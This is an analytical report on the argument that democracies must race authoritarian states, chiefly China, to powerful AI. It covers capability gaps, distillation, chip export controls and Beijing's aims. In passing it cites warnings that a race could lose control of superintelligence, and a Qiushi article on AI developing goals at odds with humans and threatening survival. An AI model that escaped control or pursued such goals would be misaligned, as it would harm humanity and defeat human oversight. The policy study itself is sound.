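# Whether AI agreements with China and other authoritarian states would hold, and how such states might use advanced AI against their populations

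## What is the argument about rival states and powerful AI?

The United States and China lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and American debates over whether to restrict the technology usually turn to what China would do. People who oppose strict limits often grant that AI could become dangerous, but they argue that rival governments would build it anyway, that no agreement with those governments would hold, and that dictators would use it for repression. On this view, a democracy that stopped its own companies would only let a worse government take the lead.

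The dispute is mostly about systems more capable than today's. A *frontier model* is an AI model among the most generally capable built so far. Training and running one takes *compute*, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would be at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and *superintelligence* would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of it.

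That last word now has two meanings in Washington. On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations, in the words that Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He meant AI in general. He later signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", and according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* the order gives the new term the definition that US law already gives to AI. (A spam filter would probably qualify.)

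The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, and they did mean machines that surpass people. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The usual objection to such a bill is the one about rival states, which in full goes like this:

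1. If a democracy banned powerful AI at home, other states would go on developing it.
2. An agreement with authoritarian rivals to hold back would not last.
3. An authoritarian government that gained powerful AI would use it against its own people, and perhaps against other countries.
4. Therefore democracies should build it first.

Few people state the argument premise by premise. The closest scholarly version is in *Against racing to AGI*, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose the argument, reconstruct a view they call "AGI Racing". This view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would let a state dominate all others, that national security therefore depends on who gets it, and that some rival is racing for it or probably will. This version concerns national self-interest. The argument about repression is more demanding because the race is also supposed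 to protect people living under the rival government.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the view with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, but when both race, each ends up worse off than if both had held back.

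A promise to hold back does not by itself change these payoffs, so each side would still gain by breaking it. The two states would need a *stable agreement*, meaning one that stays in each party's interest to keep. For that, racing alone would have to become less rewarding than joint restraint, perhaps because inspections were backed by the threat of retaliation or because both states feared the technology itself. The second premise amounts to a claim that nothing would bring about this change.

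### Who makes the argument

The argument's best-known official form is a November 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. The Commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, the top priority class in American defence procurement. All 12 members approved the report.

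In their introduction, the commissioners also accuse China of expanding political surveillance and defying international agreements. These accusations could support the second and third premises, but the commissioners did not connect them to AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter article published the same day as the commissioners' report, counts only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages that recommend the race, and finds no evidence there that China was racing.

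Trump has made a shorter version of the argument. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether it should, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 14 September he wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. Yeni Safak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* also quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who responded by warning against "malicious competition". Trump's remarks are about winning, give almost no reasons and don't mention repression.

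Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their surveillance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both passages. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching AGI before authoritarian ones, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, and Amodei, who also heads an AI laboratory, has said much the same. Yet Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, so wanting democracies to stay ahead evidently does not commit a person to developing AI as fast as possible.

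### What the conclusion depends on

The argument depends on each of its premises. If rivals would stop or slow down greatly without an American frontier to follow, a ban at home would by itself prevent much of their progress, and racing would help create the systems it was meant to guard against. One scholar argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026) that slowing American AI would slow China's too.

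If a stable agreement were possible, a democracy could keep powerful AI out of a dictator's hands without building any itself. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill are counting on something like this. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. An objection that defeats a ban by one country acting alone defeats this plan only if the second premise is also true.

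Finally, the warning about dictators holds only if powerful AI would let an authoritarian government do much more to its population or its neighbours than it already can. If it would not, there might still be commercial reasons to want the lead. Some supporters of racing have no doubt that AI would give such governments this power. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has written that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop".

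Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if building AGI first would prevent the harm, which the argument's supporters seldom state. If Chinese developers built AGI a year after American ones, China's population would still face the harm described in the third premise. To protect them, the United States would have to use its lead to stop China from building AGI, whether by force, sabotage, cutting off chips or a deal negotiated from strength. A lead could more easily prevent harm to other countries, because it might deter an attack without stopping anybody's research. Racing could therefore protect a dictatorship's neighbours without protecting its own population.

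In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China and asks, "What does winning look like?" He considers a massive hacking campaign, air strikes on the Chinese mainland, buying Beijing off with a licence, and a year of very fast economic growth while China catches up. He adds that asking the AGI for a plan does not count as having one.

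Supporters of racing reply that they expect the leader to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. Many of them also expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further, until a lead of months becomes enormous. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that leads last. He points out that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. That is evidence against a durable lead under ordinary competition, but it is weaker evidence about the period the racers have in mind, when AI does most of the research.

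Building first also helps only if the builder keeps control of the system, because a superintelligence that nobody controls is dangerous wherever it was built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers of a race: losing control of the AI, being overtaken by the rival, and setting off a war. To conclude that a state should race, one must also show that the harm racing prevents outweighs the harm it risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant most of the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument but reject the conclusion on this ground. Racers can answer that safety research needs advanced systems to study and could use them as researchers, so slowing down would improve safety less than it seems. How much less depends on the technology, and facts about China cannot settle it.

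### Which states are authoritarian

An *authoritarian state* is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections, and whose rulers face few independent checks. The definition covers very different governments. The V-Dem Institute's Regimes of the World, a standard classification, divides countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. Electoral autocracies, such as Russia, hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair. Closed autocracies have no real multiparty elections for the highest offices. They include China, which is ruled by a single party, and Gulf monarchies such as Saudi Arabia, where power passes within a family. Iran is harder to classify. Voters there choose a president from candidates approved by a clerical council, but they do not elect the supreme leader, who ranks above the president.

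The argument applies to some of these countries more than others. Of the four cases, only China is at the forefront of AI development, so the claim that others would build powerful AI anyway is at present mainly about China. The Gulf monarchies are also authoritarian, and the worry about repression applies to them, but several are American partners and buy American chips. When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission names the states it fears, it lists only adversaries: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A policy of beating adversaries to powerful AI would not stop friendly autocrats from buying it.

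### Four kinds of agreement

The claim that no agreement would hold also lumps together very different agreements. The least that rivals can agree to do is talk, by holding regular meetings and setting up an *incident channel*, a standing line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. They would give up little by doing this, and every laboratory could continue its work. A government could stay silent or lie, but that would not give it a lead in AI.

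A more demanding kind of agreement limits particular uses of AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that such a limit matters because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The rule would constrain the armed forces without making either country's models weaker.

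An agreement on shared safety standards would cover the laboratories themselves. Both countries would keep building frontier models, but they might test them for the same dangerous capabilities before release, or protect them from theft to the same standard. Cheating becomes advantageous under this kind of agreement, because a developer that skips the tests moves faster. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pursue cooperative safety work alongside measures of its own.

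Caps or halts on development are the most demanding agreements. States might limit the compute that goes into any one training run, or ban superintelligence outright. The temptation to cheat is as large as the prisoner's dilemma assumes only for these agreements, because a state that cheated successfully could end up alone with the technology. The second premise is therefore strongest against caps and weakest against talks. Evidence about one does not carry over easily to the other, so decades of success with a hotline would be little help in judging whether a secret training run would stay secret.

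The advice to build first rules out only a cap or a halt. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States would oppose "anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hurriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). But by Bessent's account, Trump readily agreed with Xi about who takes part in military decisions.

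## If one country banned powerful AI, would others build it anyway?

A rival does not always stop when its competitor does. The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme after the United States renounced such weapons in 1969, and it didn't need an American programme to learn from. By contrast, AI developers outside the United States have so far worked some months behind the American companies, often on American chips and, if those companies are right, partly by copying their models. It is unclear whether China's leaders would want to continue if the United States stopped, but there is a fair amount of evidence on how far and how fast their developers could go alone.

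### How far behind is China?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a common measure of AI capability, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, used it to compare closed models with *open-weight* ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This test is lenient, because the open model had to beat the earlier model in only 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

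Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the two comparisons are nearly the same because the leading open models were Chinese. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot, even scored higher than Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The true gap is probably wider than four months. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that American companies sometimes hold back their best systems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as wide as public benchmarks show. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a gap of about eight months in May 2026 when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were held out, meaning developers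 should have had no chance to train on the questions.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave each model 70 short tasks and had it attack simulated networks, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched American models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the long attack. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so China seemed to be catching up. But the American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when two newer American systems made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

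Later tests suggest those jumps were hard to match. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's newest model significantly below the latest American ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

In the same month, however, Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, reported that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the underlying scores on the LiveBench benchmark as 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best. A percentage like this (and the one Abiri uses to argue that leads don't last) is hard to convert into a lead in months, because scores bunch together as models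 approach the top of a test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that on a different index in late November, the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47. The article also includes a press estimate, rather than a measurement, that the gap could widen to nine months.

### What happens if the leader stops?

A gap of four to nine months is a weaker argument against a ban than it sounds, because China would soon match only what the leader had built when it stopped, not what the leader would have built without a ban. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader halts completely while the follower is four months behind. At the leader's old speed, the follower would need four months to match the halted leader, and 28 months to reach what the leader would have built by two years after the ban. The actual time depends on how fast the follower can go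 by itself.

| Follower's speed, relative to the leader's old speed | Time to match the halted leader | Time to reach what the leader would have built two years after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 months | 28 months |
| Half | 8 months | 56 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 112 months |

Without a ban, a follower that stayed the same distance behind the leader would have reached the two-year mark after 28 months. The ban therefore causes no delay if the follower can maintain full speed alone, but delays it by seven years if it slows to a quarter of that speed. The size of the initial gap matters much less. With an eight-month gap, the last column would read 32, 64 and 128 months.

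In his September 2026 essay on slowing down, Dario Amodei in effect assumes the top row. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which he wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. If Chinese developers slowed down when American ones did, democracies could pause for longer than that lead without falling behind.

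The historical record cannot show which row is right. Epoch found that the gap averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, so the followers have been moving at roughly the leader's speed. An equally strong competitor that started late would produce this pattern, but so would a developer that copied each American advance a few months after it appeared. The copying developer would slow down once there was nothing left to copy.

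If one country banned powerful AI, others would almost certainly still build systems as capable as today's. Much of that capability is already on hard drives around the world, and no law can recall it. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An American ban would not take that model out of circulation. A ban might prevent capability well beyond the present frontier, but that depends on how fast the countries behind could advance on their own.

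### What Chinese developers get from American ones

The most direct form of help is *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, adds that OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

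These accusations come from competitors, so independent evidence is worth more. *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, from the Ukrainian site GSMinfo, reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job adverts and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of American ones. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the release was delayed. One of Reuters' anonymous sources attributed the delay partly to better American defences against distillation, which suggests that copying had made a meaningful contribution to Z.ai's progress.

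However, distillation brings a student model close to its teacher but helps it much less to go further. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could keep learning from the existing ones while they had access, but would then have to make further advances themselves. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. That would fit, because American companies try to stop their models from giving answers that help with hacking.

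A follower also learns which methods are worth trying. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had an open competitor by the following January. DeepSeek's researchers did real work of their own, but they already knew that such a model could be built. Epoch's estimates of training compute give a rough idea of how much this knowledge may save. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on the ECI, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was nearly six months older. Kimi took roughly a tenth of the computation to train, though Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Some of this saving must come from good engineering, which Moonshot would keep after an American halt. But some of it probably comes from avoiding the leader's failed experiments, and a follower that became the leader would have to run failed experiments of its own.

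Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that China's often-cited advantages in engineers, electricity and data matter much while advanced chips are scarce. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cheap power can't be used for computation without chips. Qian also cites research which found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. American laboratories offer them more compute and around eight times the salary.

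This is good evidence about current conditions, but a ban would change them. According to Qian's figures, researchers from China make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, and they stay partly for the chance to work at the frontier. If Washington closed the frontier labs, some would presumably go home, taking knowledge that no distillation campaign could extract. Supporters of a ban need to address this possibility.

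### Chips, bought and rented

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation hurts Chinese laboratories sooner than a shortage of compute does, because it affects the fine-tuning of existing models, while the shortage affects the huge training runs for each new flagship model.

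The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed its policy several times. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer, could sell its H200 (a generation behind its best) to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged purchases, apparently to protect the market for Chinese chips. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that such chips were crucial to developing the Chinese AI model Kimi K3.

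On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced a remote-access rule meant to stop this. It took effect four days later. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take more than seven months to do the training computation that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5, and about seven years for GPT-5's.

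Chinese firms may find ways around the rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* notes that restricted Nvidia chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, and Moonshot is already looking for computing capacity in Europe. The rule may also fail in court. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that.

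If the rule holds, though, Moonshot expects its releases to slow. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could stretch the interval between major releases from six months to twelve or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. This resembles the middle row of the table and suggests that half speed is a realistic figure. But the estimate shouldn't carry too much weight, because it comes from one anonymous source, concerns one unusually exposed company, and assumes that American rivals are still there to learn from.

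China's capacity to make its own AI chips is harder to establish. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since, but Huawei's individual chips remain far weaker than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists two petaflops (two million billion operations a second) for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT in a low-precision format, and 35 to 50 for Nvidia's Rubin. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, says that Chinese industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and he calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Z.ai and DeepSeek are both working with Huawei on this. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, is more impressed. He thinks Chinese skill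 in adapting models to domestic hardware casts doubt on the American controls.

So full speed looks unlikely in the first few years if a ban came with strict chip controls. Staying at a quarter of that speed for 112 months also looks unlikely, because nine years is enough time for a chip industry to improve a lot and for AI systems to take over more of the research.

The proviso about chip controls matters a lot because American AI companies are among Nvidia's biggest customers. If they stopped training frontier models and nothing else changed, Nvidia would have many chips to sell and a strong reason to lobby for selling them to China. A domestic ban without export controls might even speed up China's AI development. The Sanders–Casar bill pairs its ban with export controls, which could reduce this risk.

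### Would the work move abroad?

In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, a computing industry it led. Miners run specialised machines that compete to solve puzzles in return for new coins, and the *hash rate* measures how many guesses the machines make per second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had 46 per cent of the world's hash rate in April 2021. The government began its crackdown the next month. By early July the global hash rate had fallen by about half, but it had recovered fully by the end of the year. Between April and August the American share rose from 17 to 35 per cent, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18.

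Nor did mining in China really end. Cambridge's figure for the country was zero in July and August 2021, then 22 per cent in September, and still 21 per cent the following January. Nobody rebuilds a fifth of a global industry in a month. Cambridge's researchers thought it probable that many miners had never stopped, and had hidden their location behind foreign proxy servers until they felt safer. (The estimates rest on the internet addresses of miners in a few large pools, so they are rough.)

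This is discouraging for anyone who favours banning AI, but Bitcoin mining is a weak comparison. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can split up a mine and hide the parts or ship them to Kazakhstan in a container. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips and a large staff of specialists. China also banned mining while Chinese firms such as Bitmain kept selling the machines abroad, which is like banning AI at home while exporting the chips. The United States already claims the power to control chips abroad. The November rule applies even after a chip is sold and covers later changes in how a foreign data centre uses it, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase.

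AI is harder to contain than mining in one respect. A finished model is a file, so a departing employee or a thief could carry the result of a billion-dollar training run across a border. But whoever took it would still need the chips and the people to build a better one.

### Could any other state do it alone?

The Gulf monarchies have money and energy, and they want to be AI powers. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B, then one of the best open models. It scores 104 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, which had come out two months earlier and which Epoch estimates took almost 90 times as much computation. The Gulf has bought far more hardware since then, but that hardware is American. The November rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates,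 so the United States could stop deliveries if either country tried to host AI work that was banned on American soil.

Russia is worse placed to build powerful AI. It has good programmers and two substantial AI developers, Sberbank and Yandex, but it cannot manufacture advanced chips, and the rule treats it like China. Iran and North Korea have even fewer resources for building it.

A lab that wanted to leave the United States would more likely move to an allied country. Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea all have strong researchers and legal access to chips, and an American ban would not bind them unless they joined it. Allies also control much of the chip supply. Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's best chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that any factory needs to produce them. With its allies' cooperation, the United States could keep most of the world from building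 a frontier model for years. China is the exception, and its open models are available to everyone else. If the Russian or Emirati government wanted strong AI after an American ban, it would do better to download the latest version of Kimi, a Chinese model, than to try to build its own.

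## Is China's government trying to reach superintelligence first?

Ambitious Chinese companies could build superintelligence even if the government never aimed for it, as long as it let them continue. The government's aims still matter, because a state racing to build superintelligence could give its best developers most of the country's chips, free them from having to make money, and keep going after private investors had given up. It would also have little reason to sign an agreement limiting AI development.

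Statements about what "China" wants come from people with different jobs. The Communist Party's leaders set priorities, ministries and local governments turn them into programmes, and company founders decide which AI models to train.

### What the Party's leaders have asked for

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which ChatGPT arguably already was. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of a plan to match the human mind.

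Since then President Xi Jinping has mostly talked about applying AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025 he said that AI development should be oriented towards applications, and that AI must stay safe, reliable and controllable. In its October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030), the Party's Central Committee told officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. It also called for "extraordinary measures" in a list of bottleneck technologies, which includes chips and basic software but not general AI. The omission of general AI offers limited reassurance, because chips are what Chinese developers would need most in a race.

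Xi's remarks about controlling AI are brief. At the White House in September 2026, he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and control it well. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said the part about control referred to misuse and loss of control. Premier Li Qiang had been blunter in June, warning of "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace with the technology, as quoted in ARY News' *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026).

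In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

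### What officials and companies are doing

The government's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, set these targets in August 2025. China could meet both with models no better than today's.

Some local governments do mention AGI. The city of Beijing published measures to promote it in May 2023, but they offered computing power, data and public-sector customers, which would help almost any AI company. That same year Zhu Song-Chun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in the city, proposed that China treat AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons programme. But he also thinks that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will never reach AGI. If the government had followed his advice, it might have funded a different kind of AI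 from the one American companies are building.

Ministers talk more openly about rivalry. In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI a new arena of strategic competition between great powers, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. But the essay was mainly about danger at home. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the six risks he named included a threat to the political regime. He listed deepfakes and influence operations first and cyberattacks second. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* notes that he never mentioned human extinction. A security minister with these worries presumably wants strong AI that the Party can control, which gives him a reason to be cautious about a system that might be beyond anyone's control.

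In September 2025 Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. A year later, Xiao (2026) noted in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie had both been speaking publicly about AGI, with some emphasis on safety testing. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu's speech doesn't fit that impression, although he sells cloud computing and has commercial reasons to talk up demand for it.

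As far as public figures show, the companies also supply most of the money. A national AI fund created in January 2025 had 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. The next month Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure. Even the companies have far less than their American rivals. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in the United States is about 23 times China's. (That comparison leaves out state funding, which plays a larger part in China.)

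### Is this a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, does not think China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first. In a chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he examines the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

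*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a passage in which he accepts that AI may at some point allow the leader in AI to keep its advantage indefinitely. He questions whether China is acting on that possibility. In The Wire China in 2025, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was near, that the leadership had never made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

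If so, the story must have come from somewhere else, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors trace it largely to Silicon Valley. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on their research, describes technology companies making the argument in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. These companies benefit if Washington responds by building power stations and dropping regulation. Chinese analysts also question AI companies' motives. After Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly just filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Companies with a stake in the argument can still be right, so the lobbying is mainly a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

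Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argues that people who see only an adoption policy misunderstand the Chinese system. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. On this account, China could race without a Manhattan Project, because the Party can steer private laboratories without owning them. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of one central project as proof that China isn't racing. Johnson also cites Wu's speech as evidence that the Party-state considers AGI attainable and necessary, but a chief executive's ambition is poor evidence of what the Politburo wants.

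A government racing to build superintelligence would probably concentrate scarce chips in a few laboratories, buy every foreign chip it could get and stop its companies from publishing their best models. If it instead wanted wide adoption and independence from American suppliers, it would probably encourage open models, spread its chips around and accept slower progress while a domestic chip industry grew.

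The strongest evidence against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence is Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips. By May 2026, Washington had approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered none. Fudan University attributes the delay partly to American conditions, which include testing in the United States, and partly to Chinese fears of tampering and dependence. A government that expected the race to end within two or three years would probably have accepted the conditions. Beijing might well refuse them and still have long-term ambitions if it expected the contest to last decades.

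China's open models also suggest that its government is not trying to reach superintelligence first. Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of leading models in the autumn of 2026, and Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. However, American newspapers reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told prominent AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

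This policy could change quickly. In June, Tang Jie predicted that before the end of 2026 China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed Washington. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether Xi would then license such models, lock them down or let companies release them freely. A lockdown would be hard to interpret, because a government might hide a dangerous model to win a race or to stop criminals from using it.

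### Why did China reject a slowdown?

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused unnamed parties of "fearmongering". A *China Daily* editorial compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports both reactions. In December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

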